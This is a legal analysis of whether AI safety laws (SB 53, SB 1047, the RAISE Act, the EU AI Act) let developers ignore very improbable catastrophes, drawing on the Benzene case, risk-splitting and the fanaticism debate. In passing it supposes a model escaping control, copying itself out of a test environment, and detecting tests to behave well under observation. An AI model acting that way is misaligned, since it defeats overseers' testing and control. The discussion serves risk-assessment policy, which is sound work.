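A company that writes its own thresholds will want to know whether it can leave the most improbable disasters out of its assessments. None of the laws expressly sets a de minimis floor, or minimum probability, but a court could still read one into the text. The better view is that the laws let a developer ignore harms with no evidence behind them, and perhaps trivial risks too, but set no numerical floor. A lawyer testing that view would look first at the text, then at each law's structure and drafting history, and at comparable cases.

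### Text

The best textual argument for a minimum likelihood is that the adjectives must exclude some risks. If any chance above zero were enough, California's legislators could have written "a risk" and left out "foreseeable and material". Courts try to give every word some effect, and remote possibilities are the obvious ones to exclude. The same argument applies to "unreasonable" in SB 1047 and "reasonably foreseeable" in the EU AI Act. California's Civil Code also contains the maxim "The law disregards trifles."

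One argument against a minimum probability is that SB 53, in the copy that AGORA reproduces, gives exact figures for so much else that its legislators would probably have included one for probability if they had wanted a minimum. This is a strong argument against a numerical floor, such as one in a million, but a weaker one against a floor with no number, because legislatures often leave words like "material" for courts to apply case by case. However, if "material" depends on the size of a harm as well as its probability, as in securities law, the word excludes unimportant risks, and an improbable risk of a large harm can be important.

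### Structure

SB 53 lists three exclusions from "catastrophic risk": publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute. These exclusions remove certain sources of "a foreseeable and material risk", so a harm too unlikely to be foreseeable or material needs no exclusion. Although courts often treat a list of exceptions as complete, the absence of improbable harms from this one therefore does not show that all improbable harms count.

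The harms that SB 53 names are better evidence. No frontier model had killed 50 people when the Legislature passed the Act, yet the definition covers AI-assisted weapons and models that evade control. One finding describes the Act's target as advances in capability that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". If likelihood had to be shown by past frequency, the definition would cover almost nothing. But an unprecedented harm can still be probable, and some legislators may have thought these harms quite likely within a few years. Naming these harms therefore shows that a developer cannot demand past examples, but not that a harm counts however small its probability.

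SB 1047 had different likelihood elements for different tasks. In the final text, the California Legislature used "reasonably capable" for the developer's assessment and "unreasonable risk" for the release ban. A state agency would also have updated the computing thresholds to cover models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm. These three standards make it hard to argue that a single unstated minimum likelihood applied throughout the bill.

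### The exclusion clause in the July 2025 draft

SB 53 once contained a clause that looked much more like a floor. In its July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as requiring large developers to explain "how, if at all" they excluded certain models from their safety protocols because those models "do not pose material catastrophic risks". The clause implied that a developer could judge some models' risks too small to cover, and it left the criteria to the developer.

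The committee proposed a stricter version. Its mark-up appears to replace "do not pose" with "are incapable of posing", which would have made exclusion depend on what a model could do. Suppose a model could guide a biological attack, but almost nobody was likely to use it that way. Its developer might have excluded it under the original wording, but not under the committee's.

By September legislators had dropped the clause, probably because a change in the bill's scope had made it largely unnecessary. The July bill covered all of a large developer's foundation models, with no minimum size, so a company needed some way to exclude its small and harmless ones. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill no longer covered models below the computing threshold. A company could argue that legislators dropped the clause because "material" already made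 it redundant, and the state could argue that they had decided against exclusions, but the removal is weak evidence for either argument.

The committee's September list of amendments is more useful. Legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" by raising the revenue threshold, removing audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding exemptions. A minimum probability would have been an obvious concession to the same opponents, but the list doesn't include one. The Legislature also changed a finding about balancing benefits against "material risks" to refer to "the potential for material risks", which is slight evidence against a minimum probability.

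SB 1047's legislative history gives more support for requiring a minimum likelihood, at least for the release ban. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in an analysis that the bill would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases". But "extreme" could describe the harm's size as easily as its likelihood.

### The Benzene case

The Benzene case is the leading American example of a court finding a minimum level of risk that the statute does not state. That statute, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, allows the Secretary of Labor to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. For toxic substances, the Secretary must choose the standard that best ensures, as far as feasible, that no employee suffers "material impairment of health", even after a working life of regular exposure.

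In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the clear evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA relied on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit. It expected the new standard to reduce the exposure of about 35,000 workers, and to cost industry about $266 million for equipment and up to $205 million for first-year operations.

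The Supreme Court struck the standard down by five votes to four. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since people don't call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before issuing a standard, OSHA therefore had to find that the workplace posed a "significant risk" and that the new rule would reduce it. Without that requirement, Stevens thought, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit, because thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens. He also worried that the Act would then give OSHA so much power that it might be unconstitutional.

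#### What the opinion fixed

The main result was the threshold finding, which required OSHA to show that long-term exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. The probability of harm to a worker can be far below 50%, but OSHA must be more than 50% sure that this probability is large enough to be significant.

Stevens did not require OSHA to have scientific certainty. It could rely on cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if that led it to overprotect workers. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it.

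Four justices joined the part of the opinion that required a significant risk, but only three endorsed the part that contained the numbers and the burden of proof, which Justice Powell did not join. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the standard because he believed Congress had unconstitutionally left a basic policy choice to the Secretary.

#### What it left open

The two examples differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens gave no rule for risks between them. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that judging significance would depend largely on policy. The plurality also did not decide whether OSHA's own evidence could have justified the standard. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is roughly 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker, or 1 in 2,000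 over 45 years of work, and the plurality did not say whether this risk was significant.

Powell added that OSHA need not calculate a risk when no known method can do it reasonably well. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, said the threshold had no basis in the Act. He read "material impairment" to exclude trivial injuries but not small chances of serious ones, and he thought the plurality had placed the burden of scientific uncertainty on workers.

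The significant-risk requirement survived, and agencies and courts clarified parts of it. In 1981, in a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not also have to weigh costs against benefits. In the Federal Register (2006), OSHA described Stevens's examples as a broad range within which it could decide what was significant. According to *DC Circuit Court Addresses Silica* (2018), an article from AIHA, the industrial hygienists' association, one in a thousand became the usual benchmark, although lower risks might also qualify. Industry was still contesting findings of significance when the D.C. Circuit (2017) upheld OSHA's finding on silica dust.

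A risk that OSHA has not shown to be significant is not automatically negligible. The book chapter *Significant Risk Is Not the Antonym of De Minimis Risk* makes this point in its title. A wide range of risks falls between the two, where the evidence is too thin to justify a costly rule but too worrying to ignore.

### How far Benzene applies to AI developers

The case helps a developer in one respect, because it shows that a court may read a minimum level of risk into a safety law that does not mention one, particularly if the alternative is very expensive regulation of remote dangers. The argument for such a minimum is easier under SB 53 than it was in 1980, because "material" describes the risk in SB 53, while in the 1970 Act it described the injury.

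That argument depends on a statute's wording, as the later case *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) shows. The Food and Drug Administration had approved two cosmetic dyes, estimating the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 9 million for one and 1 in 19 billion for the other. A federal statute barred any colour additive that caused cancer in people or animals. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial but refused to create an exception because the wording was too rigid. The American AI laws use the flexible words "material" and "unreasonable", so on this point they are closer to Benzene.

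The comparison is poor in other respects. Benzene concerned a federal agency's power to write rules, which the agency had to justify. SB 53 places duties directly on companies. The Attorney General would have to prove a violation in court, but a company could hardly defend a missing assessment by saying that the state had not proved the risk. Chief Justice Burger, who joined the plurality, thought the Secretary had authority to refrain from regulating "insignificant or de minimis risks", but a regulated company does not necessarily share that public official's discretion. Stevens's constitutional worry about delegating power to an agency also has no direct counterpart in SB 53, although a company could argue that a law with million-dollar penalties must give fair notice of what it covers.

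The type of duty matters even more. Stevens noted that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed below a properly set limit, to check whether the limit was low enough. So officials could gather information about smaller risks even under the opinion that created the significant-risk requirement. SB 53's assessments and reports resemble that monitoring more than the benzene limit. The Benzene decision is therefore better authority for reading a minimum likelihood into SB 1047's release ban than into SB 53's disclosure duties.

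Stevens's figures are also easy to misuse because they describe the chance that one person will die, while the probabilities in the three invented AI scenarios describe the chance that an event will happen. If all 10,000 victims of the biological release in scenario B were among 340 million Americans, each American's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 3.4 billion a year. In scenario C, an escaped model kills everyone, so each person's chance of dying is the same as the chance of the event, one in a billion. A lawyer who quotes "one in a billion" to argue that the escape is too unlikely to count is comparing the risk of one person's death with the risk of everyone's.

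### Three kinds of floor

Lawyers who call a risk "too remote" may have different tests in mind. A fixed probability excludes every risk below a certain figure, such as one in a million a year. An evidence floor excludes harms for which nobody can offer test results, past incidents or a plausible causal path, whatever probability someone assigns them. A triviality floor excludes risks that a sensible person would consider unimportant after taking everything about them into account.

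| Law | Fixed probability | Evidence floor | Triviality floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No support | Some: "reasonably capable" requires a basis for thinking the model could do it | Some, for the release ban; little for cheap safeguards |
| First RAISE Act | No support | Strong for human misuse, which had to be "reasonably foreseeable" | Some, for the deployment ban |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | No support | Strong: "foreseeable" | Strong: "material" |
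| EU AI Act and Code | None, unless the provider sets one in its acceptance criteria | Strong for risks the Code does not specify | Weak until the provider decides what is acceptable |

The evidence floor has the best support overall. It gives "foreseeable" a natural meaning and matches the distinction in *Pfizer* between a risk with some scientific support and a purely hypothetical one. It also accounts for new facts. If a model that had never shown any ability to evade control copied itself to an outside server during a test, the developer would immediately have to treat escape as a real possibility, even if nobody could yet estimate its probability.

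Reading "material" to exclude trivial risks fits the word's meaning, but it does not reliably exclude improbable catastrophes. Few people would call a well-supported 1-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths trivial. Under SB 1047, whether a risk was trivial would also have depended on the cost of guarding against it, since even a remote risk could justify an inexpensive safeguard.

### Splitting one risk into many

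Even if a legislature is willing to set a fixed probability floor, a developer could avoid it by dividing one risk into many smaller ones. Suppose the floor is one in a million and the chance of a biological release is 1 in 100,000, as in the earlier example. The developer lists 20 pathogens, 10 ways of obtaining each one and 5 kinds of release site, which makes 1,000 routes. If the routes are equally likely and no two happen together, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the floor. The developer could dismiss them one at a time and never assess the biological risk, although the chance of a release is still 1 in 100,000.

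Stevens's own example has this problem. A one-in-a-billion risk of death from one drink seems negligible, but it grows to about 1 in 7,800 for somebody who drinks five glasses a day for 70 years, or almost 128,000 drinks. If 230 million people, roughly the American population in 1980, drank that much, about one would die every day.

The natural reply is that a developer must group risks by outcome and add up the likelihoods of all the routes to the same kind of harm. California's Supreme Court did something similar with small sums in *Troester v. Starbucks* (2018). A shift supervisor had spent a few unpaid minutes closing the shop after each late shift, which came to nearly 13 hours and $102.67 in wages over 17 months. Starbucks argued that the time was trifling, but the court refused to excuse the company from paying for it.

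#### Whether the definitions group risks

SB 1047 fairly clearly grouped the possible harms together, because its ban concerned the risk of "a critical harm". Any qualifying harm, by any route, added to that risk. The first RAISE Act's phrase "unreasonable risk of critical harm" worked the same way.

SB 53 is less clear. The words "any of the following" in its definition of catastrophic risk favour a single total. But the Act refers to "catastrophic risks" in the plural, so a developer could reasonably assess weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control separately. Nothing in the Act suggests that each pathogen or release site is a separate risk.

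Splitting a total risk into the Act's own categories has a limited effect, because at least one group must carry an equal share or more. With three groups, at least one carries a third of the total or more. Separating every weapon and crime the definition names gives only ten groups: four kinds of weapon, cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft and loss of control. If the total risk were 1 in 100,000, at least one of the ten would still be one in a million or higher. A developer would have to invent its own categories to get every part below one in a million.

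The EU's Code of Practice offers more protection because it requires a judgement on overall systemic risk, but that judgement covers only the scenarios the provider has listed.

#### The opposite problem

A developer can also group scenarios too broadly. If it adds the probabilities of the three invented scenarios together, the grid attack alone puts the total far above the floor, so the floor excludes none of them. An improbable catastrophe would then count only because the same model posed a more likely one.

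The three categories in SB 53 are a sensible compromise, but they don't remove the difficulty. Suppose the chance that a model escapes control and kills at least 51 people is 1 in 50,000, and the chance that it escapes and kills everybody is 1 in a billion. Both outcomes belong to the loss-of-control category, which easily passes a floor of 1 in a million. The developer must therefore assess loss of control, but the floor doesn't determine how much of that assessment should address human extinction.

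An evidence floor is harder to manipulate. If tests show that a model can help people make pathogens, that evidence applies to all 1,000 routes, however finely the developer divides them. A triviality floor is also somewhat resistant to splitting, because a sensible reader would consider the danger as a whole.

### Writing a clear floor

A legislature that wanted a numerical floor would need much more than a number. It would have to fix the period, the unit, the treatment of safeguards and the way to group risks, and decide who must prove that a risk is below the line. A clause for SB 53 might read:

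> "Catastrophic risk" does not include a risk from a frontier model if the developer shows that the combined probability of all incidents under a single subparagraph of this definition is below one in one million in every 12-month period. The developer must count safeguards only as they work in practice and allow for error in its estimate, and it must not divide a subparagraph into smaller categories.

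Such a clause would give companies a clear target and keep some very unlikely disasters out of their reports. But it would save them less work than they might expect, because a developer cannot show that a risk is below one in a million without assessing it. A floor therefore makes little sense as a limit on the duty to assess, though it could sensibly limit later duties, such as publishing a detailed account of the risk or paying for extra safeguards.

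A numerical threshold of one in a million would lead to false precision. Suppose a developer's analysis puts a risk far below that threshold, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1 in 100. That possibility alone adds one in a million to the risk, which is enough to reach the threshold. Companies would also have a reason to favour whichever method produced the lowest figure, and a regulator would need considerable expertise to object.

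A single probability floor would apply equally to 51 deaths and 8 billion, so the legislature could lower the floor as the death toll rises. Dutch planners have long used a sliding guide for hazardous plants: 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extending that scale to 10,000 deaths gives 1 in 100 billion, a probability that no existing test of an AI model could establish.

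A drafter who only wants to keep science fiction out of safety reports does not need a numerical threshold. The clause could exclude any harm unless a test result, incident or published technical analysis supports the steps by which the model would contribute to it. A developer's duty to address the escape in scenario C would then depend largely on whether its models had shown any sign of evading control, which an auditor could check.

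## Checking whether enormous stakes override tiny probabilities

An evidence floor excludes catastrophes that somebody has made up. It helps less with a catastrophe that has some evidence behind it, a minute probability and billions of potential victims. If a legal duty weighs probability against size, enormous size might offset almost any improbability. A developer could then have to spend more on preventing a remote extinction scenario than on preventing a disaster that may well happen within decades.

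### The fanaticism objection

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) compares a certain gain of value v with a gamble that gives a tiny probability p of a much larger value V, and otherwise nothing. Fanaticism is the claim that, for any p above zero and any finite v, some finite V is large enough to make the gamble better. Anyone who ranks options by expected value must accept this if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, because p × V is greater than v whenever V is greater than v ÷ p.

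*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) describes a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of producing a billion billion billion happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, so expected value theory favours it, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The fanaticism objection is that any theory with this result must be wrong.

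Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. Kosonen sets out one argument for it in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. A person has a year to live, and the devil offers to trade it for a 0.999 probability of ten happy years, then to trade that for a 0.999² probability of a hundred, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is below one in 10^21. To avoid fanaticism, a person has to either refuse one of these trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

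Barrett thinks it is more reasonable to discount tiny probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

The legal question concerns losses, and in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas also define versions of the problem for bad outcomes. A fanatical legal rule would require any precaution, however burdensome, against any probability above zero, provided the possible harm was large enough. A court could reject such a rule as absurd without settling the philosophical question. American courts generally avoid absurd results where a statute's words allow another reading, so this objection matters most where the words are vague.

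### Which wording can become fanatical

A severity threshold, such as the one in California's SB 53, cannot by itself make enormous stakes override tiny probabilities, because deaths beyond the threshold make no difference. If "material" requires a minimum probability, that minimum is the same for 51 deaths as for 8 billion.

If a test scales with severity, the minimum probability it requires falls towards zero as the harm grows, which makes a fanatical reading possible.

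| Wording | Does extra severity lower the probability needed? | Can it become fanatical? |
|---|---|---|
| "Critical harm" in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | No | No |
| "Unreasonable risk" in the same two texts | Yes | Yes |
| "More than 50 people" in the three current state laws | No | No |
| "Material", if it means a minimum probability | No | No |
| "Material", if it means probability weighed against magnitude, as in *Basic v. Levinson* | Yes | Yes |
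| "Risk" in the EU AI Act | Yes, if the provider multiplies probability by severity | Yes, on that method |

SB 53 appears twice because its definition combines a fixed threshold with an adjective that may or may not scale.

Fixed thresholds have a serious drawback. They give a developer no more reason to act on a 1-in-200 chance of killing everybody than on a 1-in-200 chance of killing 51 people, which few legislators would want. Barrett finds a similar fault in the way some philosophers try to avoid fanaticism, which is to cap how much an outcome can matter. Barrett objects that a cap also affects likely outcomes, so that a 90% chance of an enormous gain can rank below a small certain one.

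#### The limit set by the world's population

Fanaticism in the strict sense requires harms that can grow without limit. The American definitions refer to death, injury and property damage, and a person who is never born does not die. If a court counts only living people, the largest possible death toll is about 8 billion. At $10 million per life, which is close to the figures American agencies use, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. A precaution costing $50 million a year would then be worth buying only if it reduced the yearly risk of extinction by at least 1 in 1.6 billion.

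That limit is still very low, and it falls with the price of the precaution. A $50,000 precaution would be worth buying at a probability of 1 in 1.6 trillion. Kosonen likewise notes that caps in general can still give results that seem fanatical if they are high enough.

Counting future generations would lower the limit further. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) describes the longtermist view that the far future matters most because an enormous number of people might exist in it. If an extinction also counted as the loss of a trillion future people, the $50 million precaution would be worth buying at a probability of about 1 in 200 billion. The American texts give little support for counting future people this way. The EU's reference to effects on "society as a whole" leaves more room, but putting a price on people who do not yet exist would be a large step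 for a court.

### The Hand formula applied to the three scenarios

Suppose a developer can eliminate any one of the three scenarios for $50 million a year. The Hand formula requires the precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

| Scenario | Expected loss per year | $50 million precaution required? | Required with a floor of one in a million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grid attack, 1 in 200 | $10 million | No | No |
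| B: biological release, 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 deaths, or $1 million | No | No, but the risk still counts |
| C: escape, 1 in 1 billion | 8 deaths, or $80 million | Yes | No, because the risk drops out |

The formula therefore requires the developer to spend $50 million a year on preventing the escape and far less on the other two. Over a century, the grid attack has about a 39% chance of happening at least once, while the escape has a chance of 1 in 10 million. The fanaticism objection applies to this legal formula because the developer would spend $5 billion over that century and almost certainly prevent nothing.

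The floor excludes the escape from consideration and keeps the biological release, but it does not make preventing the release worth $50 million a year. The developer would still be required to buy only the precautions that cost less than $1 million.

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism risk an "absurd sensitivity to tiny probability differences", and a legal floor has the same problem. An extinction risk at the floor of one in a million a year has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths, or $80 billion. The Hand formula would support spending up to about that amount on a risk just above the floor, but the developer would not have to spend anything on a risk just below it. No test of an AI model could distinguish the two risks.

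#### How much depends on the guess

The result for the escape is only as good as the figure of one in a billion.

| Yearly probability of the escape | Expected deaths per year | Value of preventing it | $50 million precaution required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $8 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $800 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $80 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2 billion | 4 | $40 million | No |
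| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | $800,000 | No |

Halving the probability reverses the answer. An estimate built from several uncertain steps can easily be wrong by a factor of twelve in either direction, which would put the value between about $7 million and $960 million.

Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem, because the most alarming one dominates the average. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that the risk is practically zero but sees a 1% chance that an expert is right to put it at 1 in a million. The average is 1 in 100 million, and the value of preventing the escape rises to $800 million. Nearly all of that value comes from an estimate the developer thinks is almost certainly wrong.

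The same arithmetic can favour releasing a model. Negligence law counts benefits as well as risks, so a developer could claim that its model has a 1-in-500-million yearly chance of preventing human extinction, perhaps by helping to stop a pandemic. That chance would be worth $160 million, twice the expected loss from the escape. Barrett notes that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if tiny chances on each side always cancelled out. But a court that compared them would be relying on two guessed probabilities.

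### Proof and causation

In an American civil case, the party bringing the claim normally has to prove its facts on the balance of probabilities. An attorney general who relied on the Hand formula would not have to prove that extinction was likely, but would need evidence that the risk was above 1 in 1.6 billion, which no existing test could provide.

California courts can also exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small dental implant company sued over a failed clinical trial. Its expert estimated the lost profits at between $220 million and about $1.2 billion by supposing that the company might have become a world market leader. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate. An extinction estimate based on an invented probability would face the same objection, however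 many lives it involved.

This is the best protection against a fanatical reading, because it excludes poor estimates without excluding small probabilities. In Europe, uncertainty is more of a problem for the company, because a provider that signs the Code could not use an unsupported one-in-a-billion estimate to justify accepting a risk.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both require a causal link between the model and the harm, which excludes some of the more far-fetched scenarios. Suppose someone argues that a chatbot's bad advice might delay a scientist, and that the delay might prevent a discovery without which humanity might be doomed. The outcome is as bad as in an escape, but the model's contribution is too slight to meet the requirement. The requirement does much less to exclude the escape itself, since a model that evades control and kills people has plainly contributed to their deaths.

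#### Total risk or added risk

Barrett asks which probabilities a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities should apply to. Tail discounting applies it to the total chance, from any cause, of an outcome at least as good or bad as the one being considered. Barrett prefers to apply it to the chance that one's own choice makes such a large difference.

Under tail discounting, a developer's duty to guard its model would depend on other risks, such as nuclear war. Suppose the yearly chance of human extinction from all other causes is 1 in 100,000, and the model adds 1 in a billion. With a floor of 1 in a million, the model's contribution counts because the total is above the floor. If governments then cut the chance from other causes to 1 in 10 million, the total would fall below the floor and the same contribution would no longer count.

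Wilkinson similarly objects that rejecting fanaticism can make a choice depend on remote events it cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt. Applying the floor to the added risk avoids this particular result and better fits the statutes, which focus on what a developer's own model contributes. But a thousand developers could each add a risk just below one in a million, and the combined chance of catastrophe would be close to 1 in 1,000 a year.

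### Other developers, proportionality and disclosure

A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would usually look at what similar companies do. SB 1047 made that comparison one of its factors for judging reasonable care, and the California Legislature also told developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other standard-setting bodies. If no comparable company spent $50 million a year to prevent a one-in-a-billion escape, the state would struggle to show that a developer was unreasonable not to.

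SB 53 gives less weight to industry practice. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Code often requires state-of-the-art methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide. If so, European practice could become evidence of what a careful American developer does.

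Comparison is a good way to identify excessive demands, but, as in Learned Hand's tugboat case, a whole industry can neglect the same danger.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, calls for measures that are "proportionate to the risks" and take account of "their severity and probability". This requirement could support greater demands as the possible harm grows, so it does not prevent a fanatical reading.

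The general EU principle of proportionality is a stronger check, because it requires a public measure to suit its aim and go no further than necessary. If a $5 million safeguard would reduce the danger almost as much as a $50 million one, the Commission would have trouble requiring the more expensive one. The principle limits the Commission less if only the expensive safeguard works, and a court would then have to ask how solid the evidence of danger is.

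The formats in the European Commission's Code, such as a matrix that sets a percentage range against a range of damage in euros, can also limit the effect of extreme severity. If the highest damage band is "over €1 billion", the $2 billion grid attack and human extinction are in the same band, so the provider cannot use extinction's greater severity to offset its low probability. This prevents fanaticism in the same way as a fixed threshold and has the same drawback.

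The limited duties in SB 53 are an even simpler restraint. Opponents of SB 1047 complained in 2024 that developers would have to prove their models safe, and a fanatical reading of its release ban would have come close to requiring that. Under SB 53, a developer that treats the escape as material mainly has to assess and report it. If that costs $200,000, including the escape by mistake wastes $200,000 but does not keep a useful model off the market.

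A remote catastrophe can therefore trigger the California duty without dominating the company's spending, unless the developer's published framework promised to rank its safeguards by expected loss. The developer would then have to follow a fanatical rule it wrote itself and put safeguards against the escape first.

### The worry that developers will ignore unprecedented harms

Each of these restraints can also protect a careless company. A harm that has never happened has no accident record, other developers may not guard against it, and a company can call any estimate speculative. The people most worried about extreme AI risks therefore fear the opposite of fanaticism, that the law will treat a risk as negligible because the harm is unprecedented.

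*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports part of this worry. It argues that evidence includes theoretical prediction and scientific reasoning as well as observed harm. Its example is that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to predict extensive damage. That is a good answer to a developer that won't assess a risk until someone has been harmed. But the argument establishes only foreseeability and severity, not probability, because physics can't be used to predict how likely a government is to use the weapon.

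The California working group also reported evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so tests may understate the danger. This matters especially for loss of control, because a model that could evade its developer might also behave well under observation. A clean test result would then be weak evidence for a one-in-a-billion estimate. This problem calls for better tests and wider margins of error. But the absence of bad results should not count as proof of a hidden danger, because a developer could never rebut that.

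Wilkinson gives a different reason to distrust a judge or executive who dismisses a risk as too remote. People reason badly about small probabilities. In one study that Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. A jury might see little difference between the biological release and the escape, although one is 10,000 times more likely than the other.

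Barrett accepts that first impressions can mislead but argues that the case against fanaticism gets stronger on reflection. For example, fanaticism implies that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any finite good that is certain, so people would have to devote themselves to pursuing such chances. Both points can be right. The studies support writing probabilities down and comparing them, but Barrett's examples are a reason not to decide solely by multiplying them by the stakes.

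Floors also have the splitting problem that Stevens's glasses of water illustrate. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a forum post, applies it to crossing a road without looking, which by a rough estimate adds only about 8 in a million to the risk of serious injury each time. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, makes the more general point that some gambles consist only of improbable outcomes, none of which a sensible person would ignore. These are strong arguments against applying a floor to each release decision, but they do not help with a single remote catastrophe whose probability is still tiny when added up across all releases.

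A guessed probability is not a good enough reason for the state to block a release or force a company to spend $50 million. On those measures, Michael Borgia, the lawyer who said that companies would not have to "catastrophize", has the better argument. The working group has the stronger case for investigating, because testing for an ability to evade control costs little compared with the possible harm and may produce the evidence that both sides lack.

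Suppose a model then copies itself out of a test environment, and careful analysis raises the estimated chance of a fatal escape to 1 in 10 million a year. Preventing it would then be worth $8 billion a year. A floor of one in a million would still exclude the risk, but under a rule that required evidence, the developer would have to deal with it.
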